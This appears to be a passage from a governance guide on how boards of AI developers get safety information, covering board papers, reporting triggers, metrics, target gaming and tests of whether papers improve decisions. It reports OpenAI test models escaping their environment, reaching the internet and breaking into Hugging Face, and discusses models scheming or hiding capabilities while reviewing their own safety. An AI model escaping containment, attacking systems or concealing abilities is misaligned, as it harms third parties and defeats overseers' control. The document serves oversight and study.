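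A board paper can also leave out how thorough a search was. iXBT's article describes how Anthropic looked for misuse after discovering the gap in its bioweapon filters. A Claude model screened the contractors' conversations and flagged 1,197 as suspicious, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. Anthropic found no clear malicious use, but only 62 conversations were read closely, and a director who knows this may find the result less reassuring.

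Wording alone can change a decision. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked doctors and others to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Among the doctors, 84% chose surgery when told that 90% of patients survived the first month, but only half did when told that 10% died. The wording influenced these doctors despite their expertise, so it may influence directors too. A board paper's author can reduce the effect by giving both figures, for example that a filter blocked 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests and let 10 through.

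A more general remedy is to have someone else summarise the case too. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report begins with METR's own synopsis of Anthropic's argument. A board's reviewer could do the same before seeing management's paper, and list the five facts most likely to change a vote. If the paper omits one of the five, its author has to add it or explain why it does not matter. This takes the reviewer perhaps half a day. It will not help if the reviewer and the author have overlooked the same thing, so directors still need access to the full case.

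### Summaries written by AI

Directors with too much to read will be tempted to have an AI model summarise their board papers. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific papers from ten models. The models often stated findings more broadly than the evidence allowed, for example by changing "the treatment helped these patients" to "the treatment helps patients". Their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such generalisations, and asking for accuracy made the problem worse.

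Those models are well out of date, and current ones may do better, but this kind of error would be especially harmful in a safety paper. "The model failed our tests of laboratory skill" can easily become "the model lacks laboratory skill", which removes the doubt that the board most needs to discuss.

AI may be more useful for finding omissions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, asked it to judge how honest the August report was, and published its answer. The model called the report mostly candid but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair. A person can check such objections against the record much faster than they could search for omissions from scratch.

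A model that reviews a document about its own safety has an obvious conflict of interest. If one of the open questions is whether the model hides what it can do, the board should not treat the model's failure to mention a subject as evidence that the paper is complete.

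## Reporting to the board between decisions

Suppose the directors in the invented example follow the recommendation and approve Model N for 300 vetted companies until 30 September. The paper they read describes the company as it was in early June. The expiry date limits how long they can rely on the paper, but they also need to know if something important changes before then.

### Why an approved document goes stale

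Model N can stay the same while the conditions it is used in change. People can find the better prompts and jailbreaks described earlier, and the company can change its own practices. Staff might switch off a safeguard for one customer who complains about it, then for another. The company might start using the model for work nobody had in mind in June, such as checking the safety of its successor. Any of these changes could make a claim in the safety case false, and managers can make or discover most of them without consulting the board.

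Anthropic has a rule for part of this problem. If a risk report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to that description or track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in the next risk report. But the next report can be six months away, and each report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so a director could be relying on seven-month-old information just before the next one comes out.

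### How far AI moves between meetings

METR measures progress in AI by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that a stricter version of this measure, requiring 80% success, was doubling every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months.

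If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows over *t* months by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>3/4</sup>, or about 1.7, between quarterly meetings. The table also shows doubling times of three months, which is close to METR's estimate for the period since 2024, and seven months, which is close to its estimate for the period since 2019.

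| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 times | 4.0 times | 16 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

If the best models can complete eight-hour tasks when the board meets in June, then at the rate in the middle row, the best models available in September will complete tasks of about 13 hours, and the best available in December will complete tasks of about 23 hours. Model N will not improve at this rate by itself, but the company's next model, its rivals' models and the tools available to attackers might.

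The measure helps a board decide how often to ask for news, but it is much less useful for judging risk. Danger does not rise in proportion to task length. If a model can do tasks 1.7 times as long, the extra length may make no difference to an attacker, or it may be just enough to complete an attack that used to fail halfway. The measure also leaves out safeguards, the model's own aims and the number of people who want to misuse the model. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so a board should not base a precise limit on this measure.

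### What the board should hear, how soon and from whom

A reporting trigger is an event or measured value, fixed in advance, at which management must inform the board. Without triggers, managers have to decide whether a problem is worth the directors' time just when they may least want the directors' attention. The board can agree on the triggers when it approves the model. For Model N, they might look like this:

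| Event | Who reports it | Who hears, and how soon | What staff do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent gets out of its test environment | Head of security | Chair of the safety committee, within 24 hours | Stop all tests of that kind |
| Anyone gets more than 50% out of the model on the laboratory test | Head of safety | Safety committee, within 3 days | Stop adding customers |
| Staff switch off a safeguard for more than a week | Head of safeguards | Safety committee, within 7 days | Set a date to switch it back on |
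| Managers go ahead with a test or release after an employee warns in writing that it is unsafe | Company secretary | Chair of the safety committee, before the test or release | Keep the warning and the reply on file |

The approval ends if the laboratory score passes 55%, so a trigger at 50% gives the committee some time to prepare.

The deadline for telling the board should run from when the first employee notices the event. If it runs only from when managers have confirmed what happened, the board may hear nothing during a long investigation. A first notice can be three sentences long, stating what staff have seen, what they have stopped and when they will write again. Some notices will be false alarms, and directors should not punish people for sending them.

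Triggers work best when they are limited to a few events that staff can recognise without judging how serious they are. If a company's agents do something unexpected 200 times a quarter, a trigger for "unexpected behaviour" would send the committee more than two notices a day, and the directors would soon stop reading them.

### Anthropic's rules on noncompliance

Anthropic employees can report a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own name. They have a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one of the recipients must be a member of the board. Since February 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

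Every quarter, the directors receive an update on all reports of potential noncompliance, whether or not the company has substantiated them. The company must also notify the board promptly if it determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk.

Including unsubstantiated reports in the quarterly update is a good idea because it stops managers from keeping a complaint from the board by never finishing the investigation. The requirement for prompt notice is weaker than it sounds, because the policy does not define "promptly" in days and the duty begins only once the company reaches a conclusion. If the investigation takes six weeks, the board waits at least that long to hear of the complaint, unless a quarterly update falls within that time.

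The same problem affects the analysis that Anthropic has to publish for certain models it uses only internally, which is due within 30 days of determining that a model needs one. If staff start using a model on 1 March and make that determination on 15 April, the analysis is due on 15 May, almost 11 weeks after they began using the model. The policy does not require earlier notice to the board in this case.

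These reporting rules also deal with breaches of the policy, but a dangerous event can happen without a breach. For example, an agent could escape a test environment even if everyone followed the rules. Anthropic may well tell its directors about such an event, but a board that wants to be sure of hearing about it needs a separate reporting requirement.

### What OpenAI's board heard before November 2023

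OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, gave her account six months later on *The TED AI Show*. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied. Besides the launch of ChatGPT, which the directors discovered on Twitter, she gave these examples:

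- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, while presenting himself as a director without a financial interest in OpenAI.
- He gave the board inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well they worked.
- In October 2023, two executives told directors about their own bad experiences with Altman and sent screenshots and documents to support their account.

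Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), gives two examples of the problem with safety processes. In one, Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. In the other, a director learned from an employee in a corridor that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval.

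OpenAI rejected Toner's criticism. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the dispute, told the podcast he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI did not publish the full review, but according to its summary, the cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board.

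Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, also replied in *The Economist* in May 2024. They described ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This may explain why managers did not think the launch was important enough to report to the board, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that nobody told the directors.

ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history, which few people at the company had expected. A rule requiring managers to report "important" releases would therefore probably have failed here, even if everyone had acted in good faith. A rule requiring them to report every public release would not have depended on anyone's forecast. The false statement about the safety panel is a different problem, because the board did receive a report. Toner caught the false statement by asking for the original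 record, which directors can do with any measure or notice.

### OpenAI's incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 followed signs of trouble. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and the press coverage give most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who is known to have known |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Models under test get out of their test environment and reach the internet | An internal team at OpenAI |
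| Early July | The agents' activity causes an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems | Not clear who understood the cause at the time |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and contains the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack but does not name OpenAI | The public |
| Around 20 July | OpenAI, having realised that its agents were responsible, begins talking to Hugging Face | OpenAI's staff |
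| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, including the events in May | The public |

*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, gives the date in May. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not recognise its own agents' role until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* shows the order of the two announcements.

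OpenAI disclosed the July attack within days of realising that it was responsible. It took three months to disclose that its models had reached the internet in May, although an internal team had noticed at the time. For a board, the delay inside the company matters more than the delay in public disclosure, because 46 days passed between 26 May and the start of the attack. OpenAI has admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

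There appears to be no public record of when OpenAI's board learned of any of these events. The earliest evidence is a spokesperson's statement, made by 27 July, that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). The committee's members must therefore have known about the attack by then, but they could have heard about it a week earlier or only after the public did. It is also unknown whether anyone told them about the May events before the attack.

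Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. The newspaper had seen the messages, but the passage Marcus quotes does not mention the board.

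If OpenAI had used the triggers suggested above for Model N, the committee's chair would have heard about the May events by 27 May. A board that met only quarterly, in mid-May and mid-August, would not have met between those events and OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

Telling the board earlier might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff knew the models had reached the internet and did not foresee what would happen next, so part-time directors might not have foreseen it either. But the directors could have asked whether tests of this kind would continue and who was watching them. They would also have been under less pressure than the executives to release the models on time.

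### A one-page regular report

Triggers cover sudden events. Directors also need a regular report to notice slow changes, and it should be short enough to read in full. The report below has eight measures for the board of Model N's developer, all with invented figures. The first six are leading indicators, and the last two count incidents.

| Measure | July | September | Limit | Owner | Action if the limit is passed |
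|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous test requests that get past the safeguards, per 1,000 | 4 | 8 | 10 | Head of safeguards | Add no customers until fixed |
| Best score anyone has got out of the model on the laboratory test | 35% | 44% | 50% | Head of safety | Tell the committee within 3 days and add no customers |
| Share of the model's use that staff monitor | 96% | 91% | At least 90% | Head of monitoring | Suspend unmonitored uses |
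| Average time from an alert to a check by a person | 5 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours | Head of monitoring | Move staff from other work |
| Overdue safety fixes | 3 | 5 | 6 | Head of engineering | Delay new features |
| Exceptions to safety rules now in force | 2 | 6 | 8 | Head of risk | Grant no new exceptions |
| Confirmed cases of serious misuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | Head of safety | Tell the committee within 24 hours |
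| AI agents that got out of a test environment | 0 | 0 | 0 | Head of security | Stop such tests and tell the chair within 24 hours |

The owner is one named person, so directors know whom to ask. The board agrees on the action in advance, because without one, firms can stay outside their limits for months or years, as ASIC found in Australia. A few sentences below the table can cover which triggers fired since the last report and which claims in the safety case are now in doubt.

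Unfinished safety work needs a slightly different kind of line in the report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a good example. In February 2026, the company set a goal of matching or exceeding the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons. It set a target date of 1 January 2027, explained how it would compare the two and rated its confidence "moderate". By its own assessment, it reached the goal on 6 October, and it removed the goal from the list on 19 October. A board should keep a line like this in its report even after the company reaches the goal, because the next model may need new tests.

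### Why incident counts are not enough

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. In 2007, an independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had relied on declining personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. Those rates mostly reflect accidents such as falls and give little indication of the danger of an explosion.

Small counts are also hard to interpret. If serious incidents happen independently at an average rate of one a quarter, a quarter has a 37% chance (*e*<sup>−1</sup>) of having none. A zero in one report is therefore weak evidence that the company is safe. If the average is two a quarter, four or more will happen by chance in about one out of every seven quarters, so a sudden rise does not prove that safety has become worse.

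Staff can produce much more data for a leading indicator. If they send the model 1,000 dangerous requests and the number that get through rises from 4 to 8, the rise could easily be chance, but a rise from 40 to 80 out of 10,000 almost certainly isn't. Nobody has yet shown which of these indicators best predict serious harm from AI, so the incident counts have to stay in the report to let the company check whether its indicators gave any warning.

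### How a colour can hide a trend

Many companies colour each measure green, amber or red. If green means "within the limit", the September report would show eight measures as green, even though all six leading indicators have worsened since July. If they continue at the same rate, each will pass its limit within seven weeks, well before the board meets in December. The share of use monitored by staff has fallen by five percentage points in two months and is now one point above its limit, which it would reach in about 12 days at that rate.

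An amber band would help a little, but the company has to decide where it begins, and managers may be tempted to move the boundary. It is better to print the measure's last four values and the date it would pass its limit if the trend continued. A director can then ask about the trend while there is still time to act.

A light can also be green for one decision when a condition for another has already failed. The laboratory score of 44% is below the limit of 50%, so the light is green and vetted companies can keep using the model. But in June, managers wrote that they would recommend a public release only if outside testers could not get more than 38%. If those testers produced the 44%, the board already knows that one of management's conditions for a public release has not been met.

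### How people game the targets

When people's pay or reputation depends on a measure, they may find ways to improve it without improving safety, and they can do so without lying. A manager can reduce the number of overdue fixes by postponing their due dates, or the number of exceptions by writing the exceptions into the rules. Staff can answer alerts faster by closing them unread. Safeguards will fail fewer tests if testers keep sending requests that the developer has already trained the model to refuse.

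Monitoring coverage is particularly easy to change on paper. If staff monitor 91 million of 100 million conversations, coverage is 91%. If a manager then excludes 5 million of the unmonitored conversations as internal tests, coverage rises to 96% (91 million of 95 million), although staff have monitored no more conversations than before. The excluded conversations can be the ones that matter. Anthropic, for example, ran contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters for eleven months. The report should therefore state how many conversations the company left out and why.

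Even an honest team can harm safety by trying to meet a target. Anthropic used to require a full set of dangerous-capability tests every three months. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out what a model can do. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A punctuality metric would have flagged the delay but missed the weak tests, which are more likely than a short delay to hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic found that the deadline had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and extended it to six months.

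Reporting every six months instead of every quarter gives staff time for better tests, but at a doubling time of four months, the best models improve by a factor of 2.8 between reports. A board can ease this trade-off by asking for a quick check every quarter and a thorough one every six months. It can also have somebody outside the owner's team recalculate two of the eight measures from the raw data before each meeting, without telling the owners in advance which two.

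## Measuring whether the documents improve decisions

Directors may decide no better after their company shortens its board packs and has every safety case reviewed. Pantelides, in *The state of board effectiveness in 2025*, puts the average cost of writing, compiling and reading board and committee papers at £2.4 million a year per board, rising to £7.3 million at companies with revenues above £500 million. She finds it odd that companies measure the return on everything else they pay for but not on these papers.

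### What decision usefulness means

Decision usefulness, an accounting term, is the degree to which a document helps its reader make a better decision than they would without it. Standard-setters needed to know what financial reports were for before they could tell companies what to include, and from the 1970s they increasingly answered that reports should help people make decisions. The International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules apply in most countries outside the United States, builds on this idea in its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018). As the accountants' body ACCA summarises it, financial information should help investors, lenders and other creditors decide whether to finance a company and how to vote on what its managers do.

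The framework requires above all that information be relevant, meaning that it could make a difference to a decision, and that it faithfully represent what it describes. Information is more useful if readers can also compare it, verify it, get it in time and understand it. But these four qualities cannot make useless information useful, as the accounting network PKF notes in its *Revised Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018). A board paper can therefore be clear and on time but contain nothing relevant to the board's decision.

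Accountants use the idea to design reports, but it does not include a way to measure whether a particular report succeeded. A company can measure four things about a board paper.

| What to measure | Possible method | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Whether directors read the paper | Records from the board portal | They may read every page and misunderstand it |
| Whether they understand it | Questions with known answers | They may understand an argument that is wrong |
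| Whether they find its flaws | Errors planted on purpose | They may see a flaw and approve the release anyway |
| Whether they decide better | Forecasts and a log of changed decisions | Results arrive slowly and depend partly on luck |

Reading is the easiest to measure and the furthest from what the company wants to know.

### Satisfaction surveys and scoring tools

Most companies that check their board papers do so by asking directors what they think of them. The Chartered Governance Institute and Board Intelligence offer a tool that organisations can use to score their own board packs. According to Pantelides, more than 1,000 organisations have used it since 2018. Of these, 68% scored their packs as "weak" or "poor", and 1% as "excellent".

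The packs are confidential, so nobody outside the organisation reads them. Board Intelligence describes the tool as a self-survey, so the 68% summarises opinions and has the same weaknesses as the firm's surveys of pack length.

The sample size is uncertain. In its results up to 2023, Board Intelligence counted over 1,000 people from nearly 700 organisations who had used either the scoring tool or a separate calculator of reporting costs. The number of organisations may have grown since then. Anyone who quotes the figure should check whether it counts organisations or people, because if ten colleagues score the same pack, only one pack has been assessed.

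The results also change too much from year to year to be a good measure of the papers. The share of respondents who thought their papers helped the board's discussion was 28% in 2022, 48% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. Companies rewrite their templates slowly, so these changes are more likely to have come from different people answering each year. A company can avoid part of this problem by asking the same directors the same questions twice.

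A harder problem is that directors cannot mark a paper down for omitting something they have never heard of. Pantelides gives the example of Britain's Post Office, which for years used evidence from faulty accounting software to prosecute the people who ran its branches. Its former chair, Alice Perkins, told the public inquiry that she did not have the same instincts for IT as for subjects she knew. A director in that position might have been satisfied with the papers. A director of an AI developer could likewise be satisfied with a confident account of tests she cannot judge.

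Surveys are more useful when the questions are specific. In 2024, 42% of directors surveyed by Board Intelligence said management was not upfront enough about bad news, and a chair who hears this can ask for examples. A good question to ask directors straight after a meeting is "What did you learn in the room that should have been in the paper?" The paper's author can act on the answer before the next meeting, but she could not tell from a score of three out of five what to change.

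### Portal records and minutes

Governance Intelligence reports that 97% of the organisations in the American survey of 2026 distribute papers through a board portal or another online platform. If the platform records which pages directors open and for how long, the company can compare this with the time a careful reading would take. Pantelides estimates that directors spend three to four hours on each pack and read at most 30 pages an hour, so they can read at most 90 to 120 pages.

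Board portal records are good evidence that a director did not read a page, although they miss any reading she does on paper. An opened page is poor evidence of reading, because she may have left the file open over lunch. Directors who know that the company times them will find ways to look diligent, and a record that one of them opened the safety case for four minutes could turn up in a lawsuit. Keeping totals for each page, without names, is safer. If the totals show that no director opened the appendix with the failed tests, the author still knows to move those tests to the front.

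Minutes show what the board did with a paper. A company secretary could count how often directors asked questions or changed a proposal, much as the studies of Israeli and Australian boards did. But if directors ask more questions after the company changes the format of its papers, they could be either more engaged or more confused. The secretary could therefore separate requests for something the paper should have explained, such as "What does this score mean?", from challenges to its argument, such as "What happens if the testers are wrong?" A better paper should reduce requests for explanation and leave time for more challenges. Minutes rarely record individual questions, so the secretary would have to tally them during the meeting.

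### What is known about whether safety cases work

Safety cases date from the nuclear industry of the 1950s, and researchers have since written extensively about how to draw, structure and automate them. Very little of this work examines whether safety cases are effective, as Leveson complained. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases "weak". All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they have no obvious reason to understate its value.

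The main study of the question is *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), a report for NASA. An assurance case applies the method of a safety case to other properties too, such as security. Rinehart and colleagues identified seven claims that supporters make, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and make clearer who is responsible for what. Habli and colleagues point out that the results rest entirely on interviews and existing literature, which contains very little systematic research.

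*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is a smaller study based on interviews with nine practitioners. They can explain well what is difficult about the work, but they are less reliable on whether it was worth doing, because anyone who has spent months on a safety case has a reason to believe the time was well spent.

Habli and colleagues think safety cases should be compared with other uses of the same effort. They do not think it makes sense to ask whether safety cases have any effect, because safety cases always have some effect, possibly a harmful one, by using money that a company could have spent on other safety work. In their example, engineers justify the safety of aircraft software with a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards, or the documents that an aviation standard requires. Researchers would first find out how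 well the engineers understood the ways software failures could endanger the aircraft, then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation.

They expect the answer to depend on the system. A more rigorous argument might add very little for ordinary wheel brakes on a piloted aircraft, because engineers already know how brakes fail, but it might prevent accidents when software steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport. Frontier AI models are much more like that software, so if this guess is right, they are good candidates for safety cases. Nobody has run the study. It would be expensive, and few companies would pay to do the same safety work in several ways. Habli and colleagues think detailed observation of single projects is more realistic.

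The alternatives are not supported by better evidence. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record but that little is known about whether its standards work. A board therefore cannot avoid the uncertainty by asking for compliance with a standard instead.

There is even less evidence for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases for AI alignment, which concerns whether models act as their developers intend, and notes that none of the cited work has had formal peer review. At least one real case has had a detailed outside review. Google DeepMind had argued that its models were not capable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their developers do not share. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a team led by Stephen Barrett examined every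 element of the argument and found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms, missing steps and unresolved defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument).

This shows that outsiders can find faults in an argument that a developer has written out, but not that the format helped them, because no second team looked for the same faults in an ordinary report. A developer with several models could test this at modest cost by giving one team the safety case and another the same evidence in its usual format, then comparing what they find.

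### Testing what readers understand

Researchers have run controlled experiments on the narrower question of whether people can find and understand information about risk. In *Model comprehension for security risk assessment*, groups of 69 and 83 students in two countries used either tables or diagrams to answer questions about threats and weaknesses in a computer system. Those with tables gave more precise and more complete answers.

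Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, compared written notes with graphical symbols for marking risks on a diagram. Readers understood both equally well, but those given symbols took 23% less time per task. The two results do not conflict, because the experiments compared different things. They suggest that an author should test a format on a few readers before assuming that a picture will make the risk clearer. Neither experiment had participants make a decision using the information.

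Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a way to check the person who decides. They worry that companies under time pressure, with AI to write their documents, will produce coherent safety cases that nobody understands. Under their method, the decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case for the claim that she understands enough to decide. She has to support it by showing that she can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. For the directors who voted on Model N in June, the questions might be these:

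| Ability | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Why is a laboratory score of 45% too high if the red line is 60%? | Later improvements could add 20 points |
| Reason | If staff missed a type of attack, can the other four claims save the conclusion? | No, all five have to be true |
| Predict | What happens if somebody gets 56% out of the model in August? | The approval ends and staff close access within 24 hours |
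| Challenge | What is the best argument against releasing to vetted companies? | Some have thousands of employees whom nobody has checked |
| Revise | What changes if outside testers reach 39%? | Management no longer has its conditions for a public release |

The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether it matters. This may be the most useful part for directors, who seldom have occasion to admit in writing that they don't understand something.

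Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, including one in which a fictional robot maker wants an AI agent to write its code. They devised tests of understanding but have not yet given them to any decision-maker, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions. Experienced directors may also resent being tested. The company can make the test easier to accept by collecting answers anonymously and using them to grade the board paper's author. For example, if four out of seven directors get the same question wrong, the author needs to rewrite the paper.

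### What a report is worth

Economists value information by how much it lowers the expected loss from a decision. Suppose a board must either release a model or delay it, and a delay gives staff time to remove any danger. All the figures and the unit of loss are invented.

- The model is unsafe with a probability of 5%.
- Releasing an unsafe model costs 200. Releasing a safe one costs nothing.
- Delay costs 8, whether or not the model is safe.

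Without a report, the expected cost of release is 0.05 × 200 = 10. Delay costs 8, so the board should delay.

Suppose staff report on 1,000 such models, flagging 80% of the unsafe ones and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

1. If the report flags the model, the chance that it is unsafe is 40/135, or about 30%. Release would cost 0.30 × 200, or about 59 before rounding, so the board should delay at a cost of 8.
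2. If the report does not flag it, the chance is 10/865, or about 1.2%. Release costs about 2.3, which is less than 8, so the board should release.
3. Over the 1,000 models, the delays cost 135 × 8 = 1,080 and the unsafe releases cost 10 × 200 = 2,000. The average is 3,080/1,000, or about 3.1.
4. The report has cut the expected cost from 8 to 3.1, so it is worth about 4.9.

Without the report, the board would have delayed every model, so the whole gain comes from the 865 it can now release sooner.

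The calculation assumes that directors notice every warning. If they notice only half, and release a model when they notice no warning, they delay 67.5 models per 1,000, at a cost of 540. They also release the 10 unsafe models that the report missed and 20 that it flagged, at a cost of 30 × 200 = 6,000. The average cost per model is 6.54, so the report is worth 8 − 6.54, or about 1.5. That is 70% less than when directors notice every warning, even though the company's tests are the same.

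If directors notice a share *s* of the warnings and treat the absence of a noticed warning as an all-clear, the expected cost is 10 − 6.92*s*. This equals 8, the expected cost with no report, when *s* is about 29%. If directors notice a smaller share, they do worse than a board with no report.

A company can also use the formula to decide where to spend its money. If directors notice half the warnings, raising that share to 60% saves 0.69, while improving the tests to flag 90% of unsafe models instead of 80% saves only 0.48. A perfect report that everyone heeded would leave only the cost of delaying the unsafe models, 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, so no report on this decision can be worth more than 7.6.

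An accurate report can be worth nothing to the board if no finding would change its decision. If the model had only a 0.5% chance of being unsafe at the start, a flag would raise this to about 3.9%. The expected loss from release would then be about 7.7, still a little less than from delay. The board should therefore release the model whatever the report contains, so the report is not relevant to this decision in the accountants' sense.

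A real board does not know these probabilities and costs, and directors may notice alarming warnings more often than dull ones. The board can still try a range of figures and see whether the conclusion changes. A company can also try to measure the share of warnings that directors notice.

### A seeded-flaw test

In a seeded-flaw test, someone plants known errors in a document and counts how many its readers find. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested 607 peer reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three articles, and between 418 and 522 reviewers read each one. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, or about a third at most.

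Training helped the BMJ reviewers only slightly. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to find errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely authors reported their research. A company that wants its directors to notice more should therefore try changing its board papers before training its directors.

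To compare two formats for a decision paper, a company could proceed like this:

1. Take an old or invented decision and write it up in two formats, such as a ten-page narrative and a three-page paper with the weak claims near the top. Both versions need the same facts, because otherwise the test compares content.
2. Plant the same flaws in both, and keep a sealed list of them.
3. Pair up readers with similar technical knowledge and board experience. Toss a coin in each pair to decide who gets which format.
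4. Give everyone the same time, say 40 minutes, and ask them to write down anything that makes them doubt the recommendation.
5. Have somebody who does not know which format each reader had mark the answers against the list.

Nobody should plant flaws in a live board paper, because directors might vote on it before anyone corrects it, and a court might later read it as evidence of what the directors knew. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, the researchers planted ten errors in each of five published articles. They chose articles old enough that the young doctors in the study were unlikely to have read them, and asked the articles' authors for permission.

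The flaws should be of the kind that would matter in a real vote:

| Planted flaw | What a reader should notice |
|---|---|
| The board votes on a public release, but the safety case covers vetted companies | The directors have no safety case for what they are approving |
| The model scores 45%, improvements could add 20 points, and the red line is 60% | The model could cross the line before the approval ends |
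| Staff closed a defeater after testing an older model | The doubt is still open for the new one |
| The reviewer's statement is dated before the last round of training | Nobody independent has examined the model on sale |

The main outcome is the detection rate, the share of planted flaws that readers find. Readers who object to everything would score well on this measure alone, so the marker should count false alarms too. *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019) offers a model. Participants searched a software design for flaws, and the researchers compared their answers with a list of 48 flaws. They calculated recall (the share of the real flaws that a participant found), precision (the share of the reported flaws that were real) and the number of correct finds per hour. The last figure may matter most for directors with little time.

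### How many readers the test needs

Suppose the test has one flaw, and 40% of readers find it in the old format and 60% in the new one. Researchers normally want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. These choices give the multipliers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the number of readers per format:

*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.4)²

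The first square root uses the average of the two rates, 50%. The result is (1.386 + 0.582)² / 0.04, or about 97 readers per format and 194 in all. To tell 40% from 50%, the company would need about 390 readers per format. Matching the readers closely would reduce these numbers somewhat.

Planting several flaws also helps, but the benefit is limited because a reader who finds one is more likely to find others. In the BMJ trial, reviewers of one article found an average of 2.58 of nine major errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If they had found each error independently and with the same chance, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) was about twice as large as independence would imply, so the nine errors gave about as much information as four or five independent ones. With a similar spread, a test with nine flaws would need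 just over 20 readers per format.

No board has enough directors to compare two formats reliably. Suppose five directors read a paper in the old format and five read it in the new one, and one finds the flaw in the old format while four find it in the new. If the formats were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in five.

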